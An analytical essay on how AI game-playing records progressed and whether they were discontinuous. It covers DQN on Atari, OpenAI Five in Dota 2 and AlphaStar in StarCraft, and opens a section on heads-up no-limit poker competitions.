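The median of 62% can be calculated from the scores in the paper. Better features and longer training thus closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between the old linear learners and DQN, without a deep network. Blob-PROST also ran much faster, making between 56 and 300 decisions a second on the same ordinary processor, compared with about five for DQN.

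The comparison may even overstate DQN's performance. DeepMind tested its network every four million frames and reported the best version, which can hide a later collapse in performance. It also gave DQN a shorter list of joystick actions, limited to those that had an effect in each game, and ended a training episode whenever the program lost a life. Liang and colleagues used the shorter list too, but did not end episodes when a life was lost. They still judged their own program "likely slightly worse overall" than DQN.

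DQN still scored far higher in some games. It scored 57,997 on Star Gunner, compared with 1,228 for Blob-PROST, and 401 on Breakout, where Blob-PROST averaged 47. But Blob-PROST scored ten times as much as DQN on Frostbite, and it averaged 778 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards where DQN scored zero.

Liang and colleagues took their three ideas from the structure of DQN's network, which already handled relative position, movement and small visual patterns, so it's unclear whether linear learners would have improved as quickly without DQN. But their result does show that the 2012 scores were far below what the older method could achieve. Much of DQN's lead came from the weakness of the baseline, and anyone measuring that lead in years would credit all of it to DQN.

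### The series after DQN

In September 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reported a median of 114.7% for Double DQN, a small change to DQN. DQN's target uses the highest Q-value for the next screen, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network but takes its value from an older copy.

The same paper shows how much the test conditions matter. When programs had to start from positions taken from a human expert's games, DQN's median fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, while a tuned Double DQN reached 116.7% from those positions. The drop could be larger on a single game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored 70% of the human level on Asterix from the usual start and slightly less than random play from the human starts. That paper introduced Gorila, which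 spread DQN over many machines and had a median of 96% from the usual start. On this measure, the extra hardware added less than the small change in Double DQN.

*Rainbow* (October 2017) combined six later improvements to DQN in a program that matched DQN's best median score after seven million frames of training, compared with DQN's 200 million. The program scored 428,200 on Asterix, against 4,359 for DQN in the same paper. DQN's score for that game in *Nature* had been 6,012, so even the starting point of the series depends on the source.

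Later programs scored much higher after training on many more frames. DeepMind's Ape-X reached a median of 434% in late 2017 after about 23 billion frames. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model of each game, reached about 2,040% after 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many as DQN used. Agent57, in 2020, was designed for the games where earlier programs had failed. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as using a meta-controller for learning in the different games. It beat the human tester on all 57 games then in use, including Montezuma's Revenge.

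DQN is best read as the first point of this series. Later learners mostly kept its basic approach, a deep network that learns to value positions from pixels, and their scores continued to rise. Greater computing power explains part of the rise, particularly after 2017, but not all of it, since Rainbow's median score was about twice DQN's with the same 200 million frames.

The new trend was regular enough to forecast. In April 2016, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who has argued for adjusting AI milestones for the effort behind them, plotted the best mean and median Atari scores and extended them with both straight lines and exponential curves. In May he predicted a median of about 190–250% by the end of the year, provided that progress was fairly predictable. Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported medians roughly at the bottom and the top of that range.

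In January 2017 Brundage gave 80% odds that the best median score at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500%, and 60% odds that it would be between 400% and 500%, which would fit exponential growth. Ape-X's 434% fell in both ranges. Two successes with wide ranges are limited evidence, and Brundage called his method simple extrapolation. Still, nobody could have made such a forecast in 2013 from the two earlier methods, because the rates of progress they implied differed so much from game to game.

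### Disputes over the human baseline

The human-normalised score depends on which human sets the baseline. Bellemare and colleagues had used someone who had never played Atari games, and who scored 620 on Asterix and 156 on Seaquest. DeepMind's professional tester scored 8,503 and 20,182. By the first baseline, the linear learners of 2012 were already better than a human at both games.

The professional's standard was low too. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) converted human world records into normalised scores and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow. A program can therefore pass 100% on every game, as Agent57 did, and still be far behind the best people on many of them. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed Agent57's claim to superhuman play on these grounds and proposed the world records as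 the baseline. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) more simply counts the games in which a program equals or beats the human record.

These objections affect the date at which AI counts as having passed humans, but they matter less for the discontinuity count. In a single game, replacing the tester with a world champion divides every program's distance from random play by the same number, so if progress is linear, a jump still represents the same number of years of progress.

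Changes in the test are a more serious problem for the series. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods had become so varied that they raised concerns about how researchers compared programs. Stricter tests now often use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so that a program can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

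*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) applies such a test to all 57 games, with the full set of 18 actions, and averages the final evaluations of five runs instead of picking the best version. Double DQN scores about 509 on Amidar under these conditions, compared with 1,793 in *Rainbow*'s tables. The implementations also differ, but a researcher who put both figures in one record series would see a large decline even though the method had hardly changed.

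That 2025 study is typical of how Atari is still useful. It compares close relatives of a ten-year-old algorithm under equal conditions rather than trying to set a higher record. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, presents DQN's step from pixels to actions as a major achievement and notes that programs took much longer to play a few of the games well. The human tester has been beaten on every game since 2020, so new Atari results show more about how efficiently and reliably a program learns than about how high it can score.

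## Dota 2: a professional-level team with only scripted bots before it

DQN had two sets of academic scores to compare with, but nobody had published a strong program for Dota 2 when OpenAI started working on it, even though people were playing about a million public matches a day.

### The game and its bots before August 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves the hero's abilities. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. By OpenAI's (2018) count, its program makes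 20,000 moves in that time, while most chess games end within 40. In the one-on-one version, a single hero on each side fights over the middle lane, so there is no teamwork to learn.

Dota 2 came with bots that fill empty places in a team and give beginners opponents to practise against. With update 7.00, its publisher, Valve, released a scripting interface that let players write their own bots and share them online. Nobody seems to have kept dated strength ratings for either kind, but the built-in bots were weak. Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players* quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who said in 2017 that the company's one-on-one bot could "crush" all the built-in bots after an hour of training. It needed about two weeks to reach the level that beat professionals.

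Academics had also done little work on games of this type, as Font and Mahlmann (2021) note in *The Dota 2 Bot Competition*. The paper proposes a contest that would rank programs by one-on-one wins against the built-in bots, which could have produced a proper record series if it had started years earlier. Its sample program walks to the middle lane, attacks whatever is there, casts spells at random and retreats when its health is low. Even specialists outside OpenAI knew little about how the company achieved its 2017 result. Font and Mahlmann had heard that OpenAI's bot learned from recordings of expert players, whereas OpenAI had announced that it learned from scratch by self-play.

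Games against OpenAI's testers give a rough idea of how fast that bot improved. Dota's matchmaking rating works much like Elo. On 8 May 2017 a tester rated 1,500, better than about 15% of players, reported that he was improving faster than the bot. The bot beat him in early June, and by 30 June it was winning most games against a tester rated 3,000, who was better than 58% of players. That August it beat leading professionals at The International, the world championship. Visitors there played it more than 1,000 times and found three reliable ways to win. One was to lure dozens of creeps into chasing a hero around the map until the bot's tower fell.

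### From staff teams to the world champions

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. On 23 April 2018 a version of it first beat OpenAI's scripted five-a-side bot. On 15 May a newer version won one game and lost one against a team of OpenAI employees, who were slightly worse than the average player. By 6 June OpenAI Five was winning every game against the employees, a Valve staff team and a group of strong players from the audience. It then won two of its first three games against each of two other teams, an amateur one in the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional one in the 99th.

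Berner and colleagues list the main matches, including several that the public did not see at the time.

| Date | Opponents | Won–lost | Setting | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | internal | same five heroes on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | strong players, four of them with professional experience | 2–1 | public | 18 heroes, extra couriers |
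| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | private | 18 heroes, extra couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | public | preset line-ups, one courier per team |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | private | preset or drafted line-ups |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | private | preset, drafted or identical line-ups |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | private | drafted line-ups |
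| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | public | 17 heroes, drafted line-ups |

The game changed a good deal between the first row and the last. In June 2018 neither side could use invisibility, place wards (items that reveal part of the map) or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. OpenAI acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. By the August match it had lifted those restrictions, expanded the hero pool from five to 18 and slowed the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It kept the ban on summoned creatures and illusions (copies of heroes), and the rule that gave every hero an invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop.

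The program won the first two games on 5 August in under 25 minutes each. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose badly (OpenAI, 2018). The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

At The International two and a half weeks later, the opponents were much better and a third party chose the line-ups. Each team also had a single courier that could die, as in the normal game. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers in the earlier match had constantly delivered healing items, which let the program keep attacking when human players would have had to retreat. The program had trained with the normal courier for only six days, though OpenAI did not blame the new courier rule for the two losses.

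For the match against OG, the pool was down to 17 heroes because a game update had changed another hero too much. Professionals normally choose from more than 100. Fixed scripts still decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and where to send the courier. OpenAI Five therefore beat the world champions at a large part of Dota 2 rather than the whole game.

OpenAI then let anyone on the internet play against the program from 18 to 21 April. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, often as soon as they disliked the choice of heroes. Without those games, the program still won 99.0%. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team was responsible for 10 of the 42 losses, so at least one group had probably found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly.

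### Ten months of training on a changing game

OpenAI (2019) concluded that Dota mainly required scale, though OpenAI had expected it to require new algorithms, perhaps ones that plan at several levels of detail. It attributed the difference between the August losses and the April win to eight times as much training compute. Over the same period, the program's total experience rose from about 10,000 to 45,000 years of play.

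The compute estimate of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the training run's cost. Most of the remaining cost came from playing the training games and choosing moves in them. The estimate also leaves out smaller experiments and false starts, so it understates the effort behind the record.

Each update of the network used a batch of one to three million time steps (moments of play at which a hero acts). These batches were 50 to 150 times as large as those for AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind built a few years earlier. A larger batch requires more machines but gives a more reliable estimate of how to improve. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times as large reached a given early skill level about 2.5 times as fast. They estimated that a run that took two months would have taken at least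 five with the smaller batch. How quickly skill rises in calendar time therefore depends partly on how many machines a team is willing to pay for.

Valve updates Dota about every two weeks, and OpenAI was also adding features to its own system. Starting again after each change would have wasted months of training, so the team used a procedure it called surgery, which transfers a trained network into a modified one without losing skill. For example, if the program is given a new piece of information, such as the time until the next creeps appear, the network needs new weights to process it. If those weights start at zero, the enlarged network initially makes exactly the same moves as the old one and can then learn to use the new information through further training. For some changes to the rules or the available actions, the team introduced the new version into a small share of training games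 and gradually increased that share to 100%.

OpenAI performed more than twenty such operations. In August 2018 it enlarged the network from about 44 million to 157 million weights without restarting training. The effect of each change on the program's strength was therefore harder to see than it would have been in a series of separately trained bots.

After the OG match, the team tested whether keeping the same network through changes to the code and the game had held it back. In May 2019 it started a new run, called Rerun, from random weights with the final code and game version. Rerun took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute, and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The original run had plateaued at a lower level. The team needed the first attempt to find out what to build, so Rerun doesn't show that the first attempt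 could have used only a fifth of the compute.

### Gradual progress inside the project

OpenAI rated successive versions on a TrueSkill scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The scripted bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored around 105. The version that beat OG scored 254. The 149-point gap is equivalent to a chain of about 18 programs, each beating the one before it 80% of the time.

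The rating rises quickly with compute to about 200, then climbs much more slowly past successive human opponents to the world champions. Berner and colleagues suggest that the early rise is steep because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently. The curve bends upwards again at around 600 petaflop/s-days, about when the program gained control of "buyback", the option to spend gold to revive a dead hero, and the team switched to a major new version of the game.

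Some of that bend is probably an artefact. OpenAI tested all versions on the final edition of the game, which put earlier versions at a disadvantage because they had trained on older rules. The same bias affects the 99.9% win rate that OpenAI announced in 2019 for the final program against the version that had played at The International. The curve is better evidence of steady improvement than of the exact difference in skill between two versions months apart.

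Outsiders saw much less of this. The program lost twice to professionals in August 2018, and in its next public match, almost eight months later, it beat the world champions without losing a game. In private, it had beaten a professional team three times in a row on 5 October, six weeks after the losses, and it won all ten of its private games against professional teams between then and February.

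Someone who had seen OpenAI's skill curves could make a sensible forecast even before the August matches. Irpan (2018) saw no sign of a plateau in the curves published in June, and put the chance of beating a professional team at The International at about 50%. The program lost there, but it had already won one game against Team Secret that month, and it kept improving, as he had expected.

### The counting rule on both records

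AI Impacts' rule yields no result for the public record because, as with the one-on-one bot, the only earlier five-a-side program with a known rating is OpenAI's own scripted bot. Random play has a rating but no meaningful date, so it can't be a second data point.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a similar problem with the first scooter of a new model, which takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. On the usual measure, that is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts leaves such first steps out of its count because every metric that begins at zero has one. Much the same caution applies to Dota programs, although they did not start from literally zero.

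The later public matches don't give a usable rate of progress. The program and its opponents weren't rated on a common scale, and the hero pool and courier rules changed between matches. The dates also depended on when OpenAI could arrange an event. Even a perfect set of public ratings would have measured only one company's progress, since nobody else was competing.

The internal record does allow a calculation, because Berner and colleagues give Rerun's rating on five days when they changed its training settings. The last two columns below show the rule's results for two earlier trends. A negative number means the program was behind the trend used in that column.

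| Day of training | Rating | Size of jump, trend from day 0 | Size of jump, trend from the two previous entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 13 | 210 | only one earlier point | only one earlier point |
| 20 | 232 | −6 days | −6 days |
| 33 | 245 | −12 days | −9 days |
| 42 | 258 | −7 days | +4 days |

For the last entry in the table, the rating had risen 13 points in the 13 days before day 33, or one point a day. At that rate the next 13 points would have taken 13 days, but they took nine, which puts the program four days ahead. That is the largest jump in the table, and it is far below the ten-year threshold.

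Five entries can't rule out a brief spurt of progress between two of them. Rerun also benefited from everything the team had learned in the original project, so its curve was probably smoother than a first attempt's would have been. Still, the comparison strongly suggests that no single step in training took the program from scripted-bot level to champion level. The public record looks abrupt because almost all the intermediate versions belonged to one team.

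### No successor by 2026

OpenAI retired the program from competition two days after the OG match and switched off the training run on 22 April 2019. It planned to keep using Dota for research on cooperation with humans or learning from less experience. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have set a comparable public record in the game.

The obvious next record to attempt was the same result with all the heroes. OpenAI had trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but did not improve fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. In a smaller experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that a full-scale run might also need only about 20% more time, but they did not do one.

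Cost probably discouraged other groups. Even Rerun, with its head start in software and experience, used 1,024 graphics processors and 51,200 ordinary processor cores for about two months, while a DQN run on one Atari game needed a single graphics processor. Dota also keeps changing, so a new program would play a different version from the one OG lost on, and its developers could not test it against OpenAI Five without OpenAI's help.

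It is hard to call OpenAI Five the start of a trend because the only later result, Rerun, came from the same team within three months. Rerun suggests that a second attempt would have needed far fewer resources, but one repetition can't show how fast a competitive field would have improved. The Great Eastern also went unmatched for decades, but the long record of warships before it was enough to establish a discontinuity. Dota currently has too few results before and after OpenAI Five to measure a discontinuity or show that a trend began.

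The years without a new record are weak evidence of how hard further progress would be, because nobody seems to have made another serious attempt. They would still affect any future count. A researcher might date the scripted bot to April 2018, when OpenAI Five first beat it, and use the rise from 105 to 254 over the following year as the trend. By late 2026, a new program would then have to be rated more than 1,100 points above OpenAI Five to match the trend. Almost any new Dota record would therefore count as behind trend, even if the program played much better than OpenAI Five.

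## StarCraft II: a laboratory project after two decades of hobbyist bots

Dota 2 programs had almost no history when OpenAI took up the game, whereas people had been writing StarCraft programs for about twenty years. Most of those programs played the original StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II. How sudden AlphaStar's success looks depends heavily on whether records from the two games are counted as one series.

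Both games play much the same way. A player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players see only what their own units see, so they must send scouts. Everyone acts at the same time, and a good player issues hundreds of commands a minute.

### Bots for the original game

StarCraft came with a computer opponent that had access to information hidden from human players. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) suggests that programmers could have written bots without this advantage from the start, and that such bots would have beaten someone who had just learned to play. Korzekwa calls this an uncertain impression, based on private conversations with people who write tournament bots.

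Outsiders had no practical way to connect a program to the game until 2009, when a free interface called BWAPI appeared. The first tournament followed in 2010. EIS Blog's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010) counts 28 teams, although the organisers offered no prizes. Buro and Churchill's *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (2012) counts 17 entries for the full game, since some teams entered only simpler battles. It reports that 13 academic and five independent teams entered in 2011, and that a team could be one person or a whole university class. Blizzard gave the makers of the top three bots signed collector's editions of StarCraft II.

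*A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, by Churchill, follows the tournaments to 2015. Churchill ran the main one at the University of Alberta and led the work on UAlbertaBot, one of its regular entries. The field shrank to eight bots in 2013 and grew to 22 in 2015. A software engineer from the United Kingdom wrote Skynet, which won in 2011 and 2012. A separate student tournament in Bratislava attracted around 50 entrants in most years, partly because a university course there required its students to submit a bot.

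The bots did get better at beating each other. In 2014 the organisers re-entered old bots to measure progress, and UAlbertaBot, the 2013 winner, came seventh unchanged. But some rivals used strategies written specifically to beat it. In 2015 ZZZKBot came second with a single strategy, the fastest attack the game allows.

The results could also be circular. In 2011 Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against a bot called Aiur, and Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet. No single scale of strength can account for all three results, so even thousands of recorded games between bots don't give a clean measure of progress.

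Games against strong humans are more informative, and the humans kept winning. Slashdot's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010) reports that a former World Cyber Games competitor beat the best bot in 2010, although less experienced players did worse against it. In 2011 Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who later led the AlphaStar project, easily beat the bot Skynet.

Six years later the gap was still wide. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* describes a 2017 event in Seoul where the professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots, one of them from Facebook, in a total of 27 minutes. One bot issued 19,000 commands a minute, while top players manage up to 600.

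By then, some bots in these tournaments used machine learning, but they did not dominate. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) introduced LastOrder, a bot that learned to choose among high-level actions. LastOrder won 83% of its games against the 2017 entrants and then finished 11th of 25 in the 2018 tournament.

### A fresh start in StarCraft II

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016 and released a research interface in August 2017. The release came with the first results for programs that learned the game by reinforcement learning. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes these results as baselines.

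StarCraft II has ten levels of built-in opponent, all following hand-written rules, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map. The learning programs played against the easiest level and won no games. The most successful one learned to fly its Terran buildings out of reach until the 30-minute limit, which counted as a tie.

The same programs did better in short exercises, where they learned to fight but not to plan an economy. In one exercise, a few soldiers fight a smaller group of stronger enemies, and the best program averaged 101 points, compared with 41 for a DeepMind tester and 215 for a top player. In another, which requires building up a base to train soldiers, the best learning program averaged six points and the top player 133.

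A team at the Chinese company Tencent got much further within 13 months. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents two programs that beat all ten difficulty levels of the game's built-in AI, though only with Zerg against Zerg on one map. TStarBot1 learned by trial and error, but its developers had reduced the game to 165 ready-made actions, such as "build this structure" or "attack that zone", with fixed rules handling the details. Training took a day or two on one graphics processor, with 3,840 ordinary processors running the games. TStarBot2 followed expert rules throughout, without learning.

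Players on a StarCraft forum estimated that the hardest built-in opponent would rank roughly between the top 50% and the top 30% of ranked players. Three months before AlphaStar's first professional match, the best published program could therefore beat a decent amateur under narrow conditions.

### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar first learned by imitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, October 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At each moment the network had to predict the type of the human's next action, the units that carried it out and its target. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players.

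The next stage was a league. Ordinary self-play can go in circles, as the bots of 2011 did, because a program may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. The league therefore keeps frozen copies of past versions and makes the program meet the ones that still give it trouble. For much of its training, it chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − chance of beating that opponent)^p,

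where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the program beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The program then plays the harder opponent 25 times as often.

The league also contained "exploiters", programs trained to find flaws, some in the current main programs and others across the whole league. An exploiter didn't need to be a good all-round player, because it only had to expose mistakes that the main programs could then learn to avoid. The final league trained 12 programs at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and produced almost 900 frozen players.

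AlphaStar's training still relied on human games after the imitation stage. The team penalised programs for straying too far from human choices and sometimes rewarded them for following a human player's build order. In a smaller experiment on one map, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Without any human data, it reached 149, below the 418 of Blizzard's easiest opponent. AlphaStar owed little to two decades of bot programming but depended on the accumulated skill of human players, which a measure of prior effort on bots would leave out.

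It was also a serious attempt by any standard. The *Nature* paper has 42 authors, including one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten.

### The matches and the argument about speed

That professional was Dario Wünsch, known as TLO. On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat him 5–0, but he was playing Protoss, which was not his usual race. A week later it also won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, a Protoss specialist who had finished 13th in that year's world championship circuit. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) made the results public on 24 January.

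In those ten games AlphaStar received a list of all visible units on the map, whereas humans have to move a camera and can see only one screenful in detail. On the day of the announcement MaNa played a live game against a new version that also had to use a camera, and he won by repeatedly exploiting its poor handling of its units.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed, citing its average of about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that these averages hide the important difference, which is when each player was fastest. MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when every command mattered.

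Korzekwa also measured five-second bursts in 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and one won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the matches, though some doubt remained because useful commands were hard to separate from idle ones.

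DeepMind's other evidence was the camera version's internal rating, which was almost as high as the original's. But that rating came from games against other AlphaStar programs, which may not have used the tactics MaNa used. The version he beat had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the main reasons for the loss, but he could not rule out that AlphaStar had always had such flaws and that MaNa needed six games to find one.

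The *Nature* version played under stricter conditions, with a camera-like view and a limit of 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In the team's experiments, both a tighter and a looser limit made the program weaker. The looser limit may have done so because the program then learned to perfect battles instead of learning varied strategies.

AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European servers, where players have a rating similar to Elo. It reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

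Even so, up to 180 players in one region could have been better. The paper also cautions that anonymous games don't show how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. In replays that players shared that summer, AlphaStar made odd mistakes, such as trapping its own units with buildings. From these replays and other reports, Korzekwa guessed that this version would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

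### Twenty-one years or two

Korzekwa's timeline combines the two games. It runs from the bots that someone could supposedly have written in 1998 to the win over MaNa in 2018, and puts progress from beginner to high professional level at about 21 years. The tournament bots fall between those dates but do not affect the figure.

A series of StarCraft II learning programs starts in August 2017 with the baselines that never won a game. In that series, a program beat a professional after 16 months and reached Grandmaster level under human-like limits after a little over two years.

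Under AI Impacts' rule for measuring discontinuities, the same leap is worth more years when the earlier trend was slow, so a 21-year trend makes it count as larger than a two-year trend does, even though 21 years sounds more gradual. Nobody rated the early programs on Blizzard's human scale, so a calculation needs some guesses. Suppose the first program in either series would have rated 2,000 and TStarBot1 3,000. The second guess is at least plausible, because Blizzard's formula and the *Nature* paper's win rates put the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat at about 2,600, and TStarBot1 could beat harder built-in opponents.

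| | Both games joined | StarCraft II learning programs only |
|---|---|---|
| First point (2,000) | simple bots, 1998 | DeepMind's baselines, August 2017 |
| Last point before AlphaStar (3,000) | TStarBot1, September 2018 | TStarBot1, September 2018 |
| Earlier rate | 50 points a year | about 920 points a year |
| Size of the jump to 6,275, October 2019 | about 64 years | about 2.5 years |

The joined series makes AlphaStar a substantial discontinuity, while the separate one makes it a fairly ordinary advance in a fast-moving field. Different guesses change the sizes of the jumps but not the contrast between them. If the first programs rated only 1,000, the jump is about 32 years in the joined series and eight months in the separate one. With the original starting point, the joined figure falls below ten years only if the best earlier program rated above about 4,750, which is hard to believe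 because the *Nature* paper reports that no StarCraft bot had beaten even strong casual players.

Korzekwa's 21-year period includes the leap, so it can't show any of this. Steady improvement from 1998 to 2018 would have given the same total as nineteen slow years and one very fast one.

Still, the 64-year jump would not count as robust. Its starting point is an impression from private conversations, and the trend line from there to 2018 spans two different games. The 2.5-year jump has a better-documented start, but its trend is based on two programs by different teams. One program had 165 ready-made actions, while the other had only basic commands.

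There are good reasons to treat StarCraft and StarCraft II as one series. Their rules and skills overlap, and their bot programmers shared knowledge. Sun and colleagues, for example, modelled TStarBot2's structure on UAlbertaBot. A series that starts in 2017 also leaves out StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which could already beat beginners. The two-year series therefore changes the method as well as the game, since it excludes scripted programs that were much better than its first entry.

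StarCraft and StarCraft II could be counted separately because a bot for one can't play the other, and AlphaStar's imitation stage needed a supply of recorded games that the original StarCraft lacked. AlphaStar also never played the original game, so its win did not change that game's record. Whether to join the two is part of a wider dispute about how broad a "field" should be. For judging how suddenly computers became good at this kind of game, the joined series seems more useful because it includes the years when people were trying and failing. But those people were mostly students and hobbyists, so their slow progress is a poor guide to what a large laboratory could have done earlier.

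People who knew about DeepMind's project were not very surprised. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and others interested in AI whether they had expected a program of AlphaStar's ability by then. Of the 20 who gave usable responses, eight had expected it around that time, seven later and one sooner, while four had no expectation. On average it came about nine months earlier than expected. Some respondents had probably revised their forecasts when DeepMind announced the project in 2016, so the news that a well-funded team was trying may have influenced their forecasts more than the record of earlier bots.

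### StarCraft after AlphaStar

DeepMind does not seem to have returned to the human rankings after 2019, much as OpenAI stopped competing in Dota 2. But StarCraft II was cheaper to work on than Dota 2 and had a public interface, so others continued. *Adaptive Command* (2025) cites several follow-ups, including mini-AlphaStar and SCC, which its developers describe as an efficient program that masters the game. Another, *StarCraft II Unplugged*, studied learning from recorded games alone. None of them appears to have a higher published rating against the general population of human players.

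Since 2024 much of the research has moved to large language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) attributes the change partly to AlphaStar's cost and its limited ability to generalise. The TextStarCraft II environment describes the game in words and lets a model choose the strategy without controlling each unit. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) notes that most models in the environment's original tests beat level 5 of the ten built-in opponents. After imitation training alone, AlphaStar had beaten level 7 in 96% of games.

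Some of these tests also remove time pressure. *Orak* (2025), which tests language models on a range of video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model chooses its next action. *JEV-Star* (2026) instead uses a language model as a planner and aims for fast, cheap control of the game. These projects test how well a general-purpose model can play without AlphaStar's extensive specialised training, so their results form a new series that starts well below the old record.

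The original game has become a test for language models too. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models play it directly against each other, and none has played above beginner level. Older models often lost because the game went on while they were thinking. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), each model has an hour to write a bot, which then plays against established bots written by people. The best model in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against the top three human-written bots. Those bots took years to develop, so the result is better evidence of how much work the hobbyists had done than of what a model could achieve with a longer attempt.

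## Heads-up no-limit poker: a decade of academic competition before the wins

Students and hobbyists wrote most StarCraft bots until DeepMind arrived. In two-player no-limit poker, by contrast, university laboratories had been competing for about ten years when two programs beat professionals in the winter of 2016–17. Both programs came from laboratories that had competed from the start.

### The game and its annual competition

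In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. The better five-card hand wins the pot, unless one player folds first. Before the deal, one player must bet an amount called the big blind and the other half as much. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to a full stack of chips, which is 200 big blinds in the version researchers use. This freedom makes the game far larger than limit hold'em, where every bet has a fixed size. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the no-limit game at more than 10^160 decision points and limit hold'em at about 10^14.

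Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who always folds loses 1,000 on half the hands and 500 on the other half, an average of 750. A professional aims to win at least 50.

Work on poker programs goes back to the 1990s. In *Computer poker* (2011), Rubin and Watson describe early programs built on expert rules and simulations as "first serious attempts", and mention algorithms that a University of Alberta group was developing from 1997. The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with five teams and only limit hold'em (Littman and Zinkevich, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*). A no-limit event with ten entries followed in 2007. By 2008 the competition as a whole had 19 programs from six countries, according to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*. An open yearly contest with this many entrants is a fairly clear sign of prior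 effort.

BluffBot 2.0, by the hobbyist Teppo Salonen, won the first no-limit event, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University's Tartanian and Alberta's Hyperborean. Three years later, in 2010, universities won every no-limit medal. The medalists were Carnegie Mellon, Alberta, Auckland, and a joint team from Maribor and Ljubljana (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). The competition ranked programs both by total winnings and by repeatedly eliminating the weakest program, and Carnegie Mellon won one ranking and Alberta the other.

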